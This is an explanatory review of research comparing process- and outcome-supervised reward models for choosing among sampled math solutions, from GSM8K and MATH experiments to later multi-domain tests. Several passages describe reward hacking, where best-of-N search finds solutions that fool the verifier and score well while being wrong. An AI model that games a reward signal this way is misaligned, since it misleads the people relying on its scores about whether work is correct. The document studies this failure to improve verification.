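# Process and outcome reward models under best-of-N sampling

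## How answers and reasoning steps were graded before 2023

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning line by line and ends with an answer. Each word is chosen partly at random, so fifty attempts at the same problem produce fifty different solutions, and a few may be right even when most are wrong. Researchers use this variation in *best-of-N* sampling to get better answers without retraining the model. The language model, called the *generator*, writes N candidate solutions. A second model, the *reward model*, scores each one, usually by estimating the probability that it is correct, and the system submits the candidate with the highest score.

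A reward model learns to score solutions from labelled examples. Its developers can label these by checking only the final answer against an answer key (*outcome supervision*) or by having someone judge every line of the reasoning (*process supervision*). Checking answers takes almost no effort, while judging steps requires a person who can follow the mathematics. The research described here tests whether that extra work leads to a better choice among the N solutions.

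### Voting, and the ceiling on any selector

*Majority voting*, the simplest way to choose among N solutions, needs no reward model. It picks the most common final answer. The idea is that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions per problem from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Voting raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The method works only when answers can be compared and counted, so it can't be used directly on proofs or essays.

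How well could any selector do? Suppose that each solution to a problem is right with probability p, independently of the others. All N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so a perfect selector, one that finds a right solution whenever there is one, succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.05 and N = 50, a generator with perfect selection would succeed about 92% of the time. Majority voting gains little from the same fifty solutions because the right answer appears only two or three times on average, and any wrong answer that the generator produces often will outnumber it.

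The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average p gives too high a figure. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a small Llama model that solves problems from MATH, a set of harder competition questions, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct solution for 96% of them. Using each problem's measured solve rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

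Real selectors fall far below even the corrected ceiling. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 solutions per MATH problem from the same Llama model. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one right solution rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest gain from majority voting or an off-the-shelf reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this shortfall the generation-verification gap, defined as the perfect selector's success rate minus the actual selector's.

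A reward model falls short of a perfect selector when wrong solutions score well. Suppose a model that only accepts or rejects solutions accepts 90% of right ones and 5% of wrong ones. If 5% of the generator's solutions are right (p = 0.05), every thousand solutions contain 50 right ones, of which the model accepts 45, and 950 wrong ones, of which it accepts 47 or 48. Slightly fewer than half of the accepted solutions are right, so a random pick among them succeeds at most about 49% of the time, however many solutions the generator writes. Iyengar's formula for the success rate of this kind of selector is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), where N is the number of solutions sampled, s is the probability that a solution passes, and a is the probability that it passes and is right. For N = 50, the formula gives 48%, compared with 92% for a perfect selector.

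Best-of-N uses the score itself rather than a yes-or-no verdict, so at large N the result depends on how many of the highest-scoring solutions are right. If the highest scores go disproportionately to wrong solutions, a larger N can make the result worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N with an imperfect reward model does suffer from this problem when N is large. It is usually called reward hacking, meaning that the search finds candidates that score well without being good.

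### Outcome labels

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) built the standard version of an outcome-trained selector, which they called a verifier. They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic and that language models of the time often failed. They trained a generator briefly on the reference solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained the verifier on these labels. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem and the system returned the top one. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

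An *outcome-supervised reward model* (ORM) reads the whole solution, including the reasoning, but its training labels depend only on whether the final answer is correct.

Cobbe and colleagues found that the 6-billion-parameter verifier's results improved as N grew to about 400 and then began to decline, which they attributed to the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and are still labelled correct. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier beat a small generator with a large verifier, and suspected that the verifier was relying on fairly coarse cues. However, in one of their hand-picked examples, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with the right answer but a faulty explanation, even though the training labels depended only on the final answer.

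### Step labels

A *process-supervised reward model*, or PRM, is trained on labels marking each reasoning step as right or wrong. It differs most clearly from an outcome reward model when a solution reaches the right answer by a wrong route. In an invented example, the problem is to find what a customer pays for an $80 coat and a $20 hat when the shop takes 15% off the bill.

| Step in the solution | Label under outcome supervision | Label under process supervision |
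|---|---|---|
| 1. The coat and the hat together cost $80 + $20 = $100. | correct | correct |
| 2. A discount of 15% takes $15 off any bill. | correct | incorrect |
| 3. The customer pays $100 − $15 = $85. | correct | incorrect |

Outcome supervision labels the whole solution "correct" because its answer, $85, is right. But step 2 is false, and the answer is right only because the bill is $100. On a $60 bill, the same rule would give $45 instead of the correct $51. Step 3 is labeled "incorrect" even though its subtraction is right, because a step label usually records whether the reasoning *so far* is sound. Outcome supervision can also label good steps "incorrect". If a solution has six good steps and a mistake in the seventh, an answer check marks all seven "incorrect", while step labels keep the first six as good examples.

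A *trace error* is a right answer reached through at least one wrong step. Comparing answers with a key cannot detect trace errors, and the solution above would give a student a false idea of percentages.

### DeepMind's comparison on GSM8K

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran the first thorough test of the two kinds of label on a task in ordinary language. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K's written solutions to serve as the generator. They trained the ORM on 96 sampled solutions per problem, labeled using the answer key.

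Step labels had to come from human annotators, who saw the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from it onwards as incorrect. Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed the qualifying test. The team chose problems where majority voting gave the wrong answer. After discarding about a fifth of the data for poor agreement or ambiguous problems, they had 1,560 annotated solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels in total. Because the set was so small, they started the PRM from the finished ORM and made only small adjustments, instead of training it from scratch.

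To choose among 96 solutions per test problem, they combined best-of-N with voting. They added up the reward-model scores of all the solutions that shared a final answer, took the answer with the largest total, and submitted the highest-scoring solution with that answer. For example, three solutions that end in 12 and score 0.3 each would beat a single solution that ends in 15 and scores 0.8, whereas best-of-N would choose 15. The weighted vote lowered final-answer error by about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scoring solution.

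| Selection among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error, with range across raters |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| ORM, weighted vote | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| PRM, weighted vote | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

Both reward models did much better than voting, but there was little difference between them. Their final-answer error rates differed by 0.7 points, or about nine of the 1,319 test problems, which is less than the sampling error of about one point on a single rate of this size. The trace error rates are even less certain. Uesato and colleagues estimated them from 200 right-answer solutions per method, so 4.4% and 3.5% represent roughly nine and seven flawed solutions. The lower end of each range counts only mistakes that both raters saw, the upper end counts mistakes that either rater saw, and the ranges overlap almost completely. Two raters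 agreed on whether a whole solution was sound 87% of the time, but chance alone would produce much of that agreement because most solutions were sound. Corrected for chance, the agreement was only 0.34 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some trace errors were obvious, however, such as the statement "there are 2 days in a day", which one model in the study used to reach a right answer.

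The PRM started with all of the ORM's training and then received fewer than 10,000 further labels. The experiment therefore measured how much a small amount of human labelling adds to an outcome-trained model, and the near-tie does not show that step labels add nothing. The human labels did slightly better than an automatic substitute, which labelled steps by matching their intermediate results and left 15.9% of final answers wrong.

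### Why the ORM behaved like a PRM

Uesato and colleagues compared the outcome reward model's step-by-step predictions with step labels and outcome labels on 162 annotated solutions. Surprisingly, the predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time, even though the model had been trained on outcome labels.

An outcome reward model's (ORM's) predictions can agree more with step labels than with outcome labels partly because the ORM also scores unfinished solutions. After the first line, it has to predict whether the final answer will be correct. If the first line is correct but the fourth contains an error, the step label for line one is "correct" and the outcome label is "incorrect", though nothing in line one reveals the later error. An ORM that judges only the quality of the text so far will therefore agree with the step label. Comparing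 predictions at the last step avoids this problem, because nothing remains to predict and the two labels differ exactly when the solution contains a trace error, meaning that it reaches the correct answer through incorrect reasoning. The ORM's predictions still agreed more with the step labels in that comparison.

The DeepMind team's proposed reason is that a reward model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can judge a final answer directly, which would require solving the problem internally and comparing the results. In grade-school arithmetic, checking that each line follows from the previous one predicts whether the answer is right nearly as well. The trace errors fit this explanation. Selecting solutions with the ORM cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only on solutions with correct answers, so a model that checked only answers could not have produced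 the drop.

They warned that the finding might not hold in other subjects. It depends on how much the written reasoning helps a model judge the answer, and on how often wrong reasoning leads to a right answer, which is unusually rare in mathematics. In other subjects, a bad step may help earn a good rating, and an ORM would then learn to score that step highly.

Later checks support the assumption for GSM8K, but less so for harder problems. Brown and colleagues read 105 right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and found the reasoning valid in more than 90%. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people inspect solutions to competition problems. They found trace errors in every model and dataset they tried, and drawing more samples did not get rid of them. So the warning may also apply within mathematics when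 the problems are hard enough.

### What remained untested

GSM8K was no longer well suited to this comparison, since both reward models already chose a right answer about 85% of the time and left only a handful of trace errors to count. Uesato and colleagues also tested their models, without further training, on the pre-algebra problems in MATH. There the PRM left 67.7% of answers wrong, the ORM 65.4% and plain voting 67.6%. This suggests that step labels gave no advantage, but the generator was too weak for these problems. A fair test needed a stronger generator, trained for harder problems, and far more than 1,560 annotated solutions, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) set out to provide in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The earlier experiments also couldn't show whether a PRM would keep improving with more samples where an ORM stalls, because the DeepMind comparison kept N at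 96 throughout and Cobbe's verifier, whose results declined after 400 solutions, was trained only on outcomes.

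## The OpenAI experiment of 2023

Lightman and colleagues collected about eighty times as many step labels as the DeepMind team had. The generator and both reward models started from a version of GPT-4 trained only to predict the next word, which the team trained further on about 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text. They then briefly trained the generator on solutions that reached the correct answer, so that it would write one step per line. After that they left it unchanged and did not use the reward model's scores to retrain it through reinforcement learning. Every method therefore chose from the same pool of solutions, so any difference in the results came from how the methods chose.

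The problems came from MATH, which has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. The team was collecting many solutions to each problem and worried that the reward models would overfit to the 7,500 training problems, so they moved 4,500 test problems into training and kept 500, picked at random, for the evaluation. A problem counted as solved if the chosen solution's final answer was right, even if its reasoning was wrong. The PRM was therefore compared with the ORM on the task the ORM had been trained for, which was predicting whether a solution's final answer is right.

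### PRM800K

Human labellers marked each step of the generator's solutions positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and moves the solution forward. A neutral step is acceptable but makes no progress, or is technically valid but slightly misleading. A negative step is wrong or unreasonable. The team showed labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. The training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

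One problem in PRM800K asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. In one solution, the labeller marked the first two steps, which state the goal and propose factoring both numbers, as neutral. The third step gives the factorization of 200,000 as 2⁹ · 5⁴, which equals 320,000, and the labeller marked it negative and stopped. The solution continues for another thirteen steps and ends with 320,000 as the greatest common factor, which is impossible because 320,000 is larger than 200,000.

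Labellers deliberately stopped at the first negative step. If a solution is correct throughout, step labels and an outcome label carry the same information. If it contains a mistake, both show that it does, and the step labels also show where the first mistake is. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision a bigger advantage and made the comparison harder to interpret. Stopping early also kept the human work similar for both kinds of label, since a person without an answer key must find the first mistake to know that a solution is wrong.

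The team also chose which solutions to send to the labellers. After a small first phase, they collected labels in ten rounds, retraining the PRM after each one. In each round they sampled new solutions, scored them with their best PRM so far, and picked "convincing wrong answers", meaning solutions that scored highly but ended in a wrong answer. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these, so labelling their steps was likely to correct it. Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reach a correct answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

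### Turning step scores into one score

A PRM gives a probability for every step, and best-of-N needs a single number per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability that step i is acceptable and n is the number of steps. They counted neutral steps as acceptable. The product has a natural meaning here. Labelling stopped at the first mistake, so every labelled step follows steps that the labeller had accepted, and the PRM learns the probability that a step is right *given that the earlier ones are*. Multiplying such probabilities gives the probability that the whole solution is right.

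The table shows the calculations for three invented solutions. As alternatives to the product, it includes the lowest step probability and the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product.

| Step probabilities | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Nine steps at 0.98, one at 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Twenty steps at 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

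Multiplying the step scores rightly gives a low score to a solution with one doubtful step. But it also penalises length, because a twenty-step solution scores lower than a ten-step one even if no single step is more doubtful. Using the minimum step score avoids this bias, but it made little difference to the results. The PRM solved 77.6% of the test problems with the minimum and 78.2% with the product, a difference of three problems. Counting neutral steps as negative gave 77.8% with the minimum and 77.4% with the product.

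A later test also found little effect on accuracy. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, used a PRM from the Qwen family of models to select among 32 solutions to each of the same 500 problems. The selected answer was right for 74.4% of the problems with the product of the step scores and for 73.8% with the geometric mean. Zheng also deleted one step from a solution, scored it again, and checked whether the selection changed. It changed more often with the product, by about 10 percentage points on average over seven reward models and two test sets, but by only one or two points for the Qwen model.

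The best rule for combining step scores also depends on where the labels came from. *Monte Carlo step labels* replace human labels with automatic ones. A program continues a solution from a given step several times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that PRMs trained on such labels do much better when only the last step's score is used. Each score already estimates the chance of eventual success, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. For PRMs trained on human labels, the product and the minimum did better.

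### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

With 1,860 solutions to each problem, the PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, the ORM for 72.4% and majority voting for 69.6%. The PRM's lead over the ORM was 29 problems out of 500. These were very good scores in 2023, but the test now leaves little room to improve, as Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists GPT-5 at 99.4% on the same problems. Lightman and colleagues also tried weighting the votes by PRM score, as the DeepMind team had done, and saw no noticeable gain over taking the solution with the highest PRM score.

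The PRM was ahead at every N plotted, and its lead grew with N. Some of that growth is expected, because all methods score the same at N = 1, where there is only one solution to choose, and a better selector must pull ahead as N rises. The gap was still growing at large N, which is more informative, because it shows that extra candidates helped the PRM select correct solutions more than they helped the ORM.

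The shaded bands around the published curves show how much the score varies when the researchers draw different subsets of the 1,860 solutions, and they stop at N = 1,000. They don't include the uncertainty from having only 500 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. If the PRM and the ORM had been tested on separate sets of problems, their 5.8-point difference would be a little more than twice its standard error of about 2.7 points. They were tested on the same problems, which usually makes a difference more certain than that. The ORM's lead over voting is only 14 problems and is much less certain.

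The large-scale experiment includes no estimate of variation between training runs. In a talk, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said that the team "only got one go at the whole process using GPT-4" because so many labels cost so much.

### A comparison on identical solutions

The large-scale result has a more serious weakness, which Lightman and colleagues acknowledged. The two reward models learned from different solutions. The PRM learned from the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K, most of which were convincing but reached wrong answers. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set more than ten times as large with no overlap. The team didn't train the ORM on PRM800K alone because it would have seen few right answers, and training it on a mixture of PRM800K and random samples worked no better. The scores of 78.2% and 72.4%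 therefore compare the best PRM and the best ORM the team could build, and the choice of solutions could account for some of the difference.

To isolate the labels, they ran a second study with much smaller models, whose pretraining had taken about 200 times less computation. Human labels for many training sets would have cost too much, so the finished large PRM took the labellers' place. The team sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

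- For process supervision, the large PRM judged each step up to the first one it considered wrong.
- For outcome supervision by the large PRM, a solution counted as correct only if the large PRM accepted every step.
- For outcome supervision by answer checking, a solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the key.

The large PRM was slightly biased towards rating steps as correct, so the team counted a step as wrong whenever the model assigned a probability above 20% to its being wrong. They reported averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

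The small PRM beat both small ORMs at every training-set size when choosing among 500 solutions. The ORM trained on the large PRM's labels did noticeably better than the one trained on labels from checking final answers.

The PRM outperformed both ORMs, but the two comparisons measure different things. Answer checking marks some solutions correct despite errors in their reasoning. An ORM trained on those labels differs from the PRM in two ways, since some of its training labels are false positives and none of them show where a mistake is. Labelling solutions with the large PRM removes most of the false positives, which leaves the location of the mistake as the main difference. Lightman and colleagues considered this the more relevant baseline because they thought MATH exaggerates the problem of false positives, which may be less common in other subjects, but they left the choice to the reader.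 Answer checking is the realistic alternative for a developer who has an answer key and no money for labelling, and the advantage of step labels is larger against that baseline. The ORM trained on the large PRM's labels is the better control for testing whether locating mistakes helps by itself.

In this study, a small PRM trained on the large PRM's step labels partly learns to imitate a far stronger model, and it gets more information from that model than an ORM trained on one label per solution. The experiment shows that step labels from a good model are more useful for training than solution labels from the same model. It doesn't show how much of that advantage would remain if the step labels were worse.

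### What choosing convincing mistakes saved

The team also used the small-scale set-up to test the labelling strategy, a form of *active learning*, in which the current model helps to choose which examples to label. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. They then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the wrong answers with the highest scores and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. From the slopes of the fitted lines, they estimated that random selection would need about 2.6 times as much data to reach the same performance. Lightman described the improvement in his talk as "a little bit better, but not a lot better".

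The 2.6-fold estimate comes from a trend line, and the largest training set fell slightly below it. That set used 200 of the 1,000 available solutions per problem, so the later picks may have been less useful. The team also tried retraining the small selecting model as labels accumulated, which is closer to what they had done for PRM800K. This was unstable for reasons they couldn't find, and the resulting models were no better. The estimate therefore applies to selection by a fixed model and may not match the reduction in labels needed over the ten rounds of human labelling.

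### Easy problems, hard problems and new exams

Lightman and colleagues divided the problems into fifths by how often the generator solved them, and the PRM led in every fifth. Extra samples helped most in the hardest fifth, where correct solutions may be very rare. In one example they chose to show, the generator succeeded 0.1% of the time, or about two correct solutions in 1,860, and the PRM ranked a correct one first.

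On the easiest fifth of problems, the ORM's performance got slightly worse as N grew. Most solutions to these problems are right, so the decline is a sign of reward hacking, as it was with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier. The PRM's performance stayed steady on the same solutions, though it could approve wrong solutions too. In one counting problem, it approved a solution that left out a choice between two balls and so gave 5 ways to exchange a ball instead of 10.

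The MATH problems had been on the internet for years, and GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training. Lightman and colleagues filtered their mathematical text for copies but couldn't rule out rephrased versions. They argued that any they missed would raise all the scores about equally. They also tested the reward models on exams published after GPT-4's training data was collected: three Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American students take for college credit, and the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions. Each method chose among 100 solutions to each problem.

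| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

(The paper's text gives the total as 224 questions, but the rows add up to 234.)

The PRM came first on the AP Calculus, Chemistry and Physics exams and on the AMC questions. The ORM did worse than voting on all three AP exams and came second overall only because voting did badly on the AMC questions. This suggests that the ORM had learned cues specific to MATH that did not carry over well to the AP subjects. However, the numbers are small, and on AP Physics the PRM beat voting by two questions.

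### Why step labels might help

Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's advantage to *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which part of a solution caused it to fail. An ORM's training labels show only that a solution failed, so the model has to infer the cause by comparing many solutions, while a PRM's labels show where the first mistake was. They expected this to matter most on hard problems, because nearly every solution to those contains a mistake and another "wrong" label adds little information.

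A calculation shows the size of the effect. If a solution has ten steps and each is independently right with probability 0.8, about 89% of solutions contain a mistake. Learning whether a solution is right then provides on average 0.5 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Learning the position of the first mistake, or that there is none, provides 3.2 bits, more than six times as much. If each step is right with probability 0.99, the figures are 0.45 and 0.77 bits, so step labels add much less. The PRM's lead on easy problems is still compatible with this explanation, because one reward model learns from all the problems and can apply what it learned from the hard ones to the easy ones.

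A PRM needs fewer labelled solutions because each label carries more information. Lightman suggested in his talk that the part of the gap between the ORM and the PRM not caused by false approvals "maybe could be closed with a lot more data". *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) supports this in theory. It proves that, for models trained by reinforcement learning, step-by-step rewards can be estimated from total rewards alone, provided that the training data cover the steps the final model will take. The extra data needed grow only polynomially with the number of steps, whereas earlier analyses had suggested exponential growth. Even so, under the paper's bound, doubling the number of steps may require eight times as many solutions for the same accuracy. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), process supervision reduces the number of examples needed by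 a factor that grows like n/ln n for a chain of n steps, or about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The two results are compatible, and both treat the benefit of step labels as a reduction in the data needed.

Evidence also suggests that ORMs solve much of the credit-assignment problem without step labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that PRMs and ORMs trained on PRM800K performed about equally well. The ORM's scores agreed more closely with the PRM's than with the final-answer labels used to train the ORM. Uesato and colleagues had found the same pattern on GSM8K. These results are hard to reconcile with a large, general advantage for step labels, and suggest the size of the advantage depends on the models and the training data.

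Lightman and colleagues attributed the near-tie that Uesato and colleagues reported in 2022 to the amount of labelling. In Lightman's small-scale curves, a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly what Uesato's team had compared. Lightman's team argued that with more step labels, the PRM would have outperformed the ORM. This explanation fits both experiments, and the results with small models make it unlikely that the strength of GPT-4 was the deciding factor. But Lightman's team also switched from GSM8K to MATH and never varied the number of step labels on GSM8K, so harder problems could account for part of the change.

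## Later tests of the advantage, 2023 to 2026

Few research groups could pay for 800,000 human labels, so most later tests used step labels made by a program or another language model. These cheaper labels let researchers repeat the comparison with other generators and in other subjects. But the labels also contained more mistakes, so a weak result for a PRM could be due to poor labels rather than a flaw in process supervision.

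### Step labels from an answer key

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a PRM without any human step labels. They used Monte Carlo step labels instead: a 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight continuations from each step, and the step counted as good if at least one reached the right answer. Labelling a ten-step solution this way takes eighty continuations, but the method needs only the answer key that an ORM also needs. The team labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, and trained both the PRM and the ORM on these solutions. This avoids a weakness of OpenAI's main result, which compared reward models trained on different solutions.

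A wrong step can still lead to the right answer. The false step about the discount in the earlier coat and hat example does, and this method would mark it good. More continuations can make the labels worse. If the model has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer after a wrong step, at least one of four continuations will succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of eight 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter model, 86% of the labels were right, and label accuracy fell when they added more continuations.

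They then let each method choose among 256 solutions per problem. The MATH problems were the same 500 that OpenAI had used.

| Generator | Test set | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| LLemma-34B | MATH | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
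| DeepSeek-67B | MATH | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

The PRM won all six comparisons. It led the ORM by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH, which fits the near-tie DeepMind found on GSM8K and the clearer lead OpenAI found on MATH. But the smallest MATH lead is only eight or nine problems. With the LLaMA2-70B generator, the PRM's lead over both other methods grew as N rose from 1 to 256, as it had in Lightman's curves.

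The growth depended on the size of the reward model. As N rose, 70-billion-parameter reward models selected better solutions and 7-billion-parameter ones selected worse solutions. A small reward model did worse than voting when it selected among a large generator's solutions. A PRM also did worse than voting on MATH, 41.1% to 42.3%, after the team improved its 7-billion-parameter generator through reinforcement learning and left the PRM unchanged. Step labels therefore don't prevent a decline at large N if the reward model is too weak for the generator.

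On MATH, the Math-Shepherd PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels. But it was trained on four times as much data, and its training solutions resembled the ones it scored, whereas GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the automatic labels were as good as human ones.

### Choosing answers and finding mistakes

Alibaba's Qwen team looked at label quality more directly in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They followed the Math-Shepherd recipe on a larger scale, with about 3 million training solutions. In the first of two tests, each of their PRMs chose among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter generator, and the team averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics and science benchmarks.

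The second test, ProcessBench, measures whether a model can find mistakes. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as sound. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mainly because too few experts agreed. A model's F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often it finds the first mistake in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a sound one, so a model that accepts every solution scores zero.

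| Selector | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 66.2% | – |
| 7B PRM, human labels (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| 7B PRM, Monte Carlo labels | 65.5% | 40.2 |
| 7B PRM, filtered labels | 67.6% | 73.5 |
| 72B PRM, filtered labels | 69.3% | 78.3 |
| 72B ORM | 68.9% | 38.9 |

(7B and 72B stand for 7 and 72 billion parameters. A perfect selector would have reached 74.7%.)

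The PRM trained on human labels was much better at finding mistakes than the one trained on Monte Carlo labels, but slightly worse at choosing answers. Neither beat voting. Most of the human-labelled PRM's gap to voting came from two of the seven benchmarks, Minerva Math and MMLU STEM. On MATH, the only source of problems in PRM800K, it was 0.2 points behind voting.

Best-of-N can penalise a good step checker because it counts only final answers. Suppose one solution reaches the right answer through a false step, and another reaches a wrong answer through a subtle mistake that the PRM misses. A strict PRM rejects the first solution and picks the second, which best-of-N counts as a failure. A PRM that misses both mistakes may pick the first, which counts as a success. The Qwen team had people check solutions from its generator that reached the right answer, and found flawed steps in 5.1% of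 those for GSM8K, 11.9% for MATH, 27.4% for OlympiadBench and 43.4% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Zheng and colleagues found a similar rise across their twelve generators, from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. On harder problems, a strict PRM will therefore more often reject a solution that best-of-N would have counted as right.

This penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the PRMs that found the most mistakes also chose the best answers. The team trained these PRMs on filtered data, keeping a solution only if a 72-billion-parameter language model, which judged every step, and the Monte Carlo labels placed the first mistake at the same step. Filtering halved the data from 3 million solutions to 1.5 million but raised the F1 score of a 7-billion-parameter PRM from 40.2 to 66.5, so noisy labels had been a large part of the problem.

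The two 72-billion-parameter models give a rough comparison of a PRM with an ORM, though the ORM came from an earlier project with different training. At N = 8 the PRM led by only 0.4 points, but a test with eight solutions can't show whether the lead grows at large N, as it did in OpenAI's experiment. The team also ran a test with 64 solutions on six benchmarks, where the ORM led on average, 60.5% to 59.2%. That lead depends on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, of which the ORM got 11 right and the PRM 7. Without AIME, the PRM leads by about one point. On the 500 MATH problems the PRM led 87.8% to 82.0%, the same 5.8-point gap as in OpenAI's experiment.

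### Beyond mathematics

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained four kinds of reward model under one protocol. Two were an ORM and a PRM that only output scores, like those described so far. The other two were language models that write out a check, one for the whole solution and the other step by step, before giving a verdict. These two models' score is the probability of a "yes" verdict, averaged over several written checks.

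In mathematics, the researchers trained all four kinds of model on PRM800K and had them choose among 16 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. The score-only PRM beat the score-only ORM, and the smaller of the two ORMs they trained did worse than voting. Their ORM was trained on labels for whether every step was correct, as in OpenAI's small-scale comparison with the stricter ORM, so the result supports the claim that it helps to know where the mistake is. But few solutions in PRM800K are correct throughout, so the ORM may have been at a disadvantage. Among the models that write out their checks, the ORM did slightly better than the PRM.

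The second test used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options in 14 subjects, including law, history and engineering. The score-only PRM and ORM performed about equally well. The ORM that writes out its check did best overall, and the PRM that writes out its check did worst. This pattern held for solutions from five generators. Because it writes out its check, the best ORM needed about 0.057 seconds per solution, over a hundred times as long as the score-only models.

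Lee and colleagues offer several reasons for the PRMs' weaker results outside mathematics. One is noise in the step labels, which came from a 70-billion-parameter language model, whereas the ORM's labels came from an answer key. When the researchers deliberately flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the score-only PRM's accuracy fell sharply. The tie across 14 subjects is therefore between an ORM trained on good labels and PRMs trained on doubtful ones, and carefully made human step labels might have given a different result. The comparison is still the relevant one for developers who can't afford to have lawyers and doctors label steps.

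A second reason is length. Multiplying step scores is the same as adding their logarithms, so a small error at every step accumulates. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected squared error of a PRM's log score is at least

(σ² − 2kρ)T,

where T is the number of steps, σ² is a lower limit on the average variance of the error per step, and the term 2kρ allows errors at steps up to k apart to cancel partly. The bound on an ORM's error doesn't grow with T, but mostly because the theorem assumes that the variance of its error stays limited at any length. Both results concern the error in the score and not the accuracy of the choice. A PRM that gave every solution half the score it deserved would have a large error and still pick the same solutions as before. The theorem also covers multiplied scores, whereas the experiments used the lowest step score.

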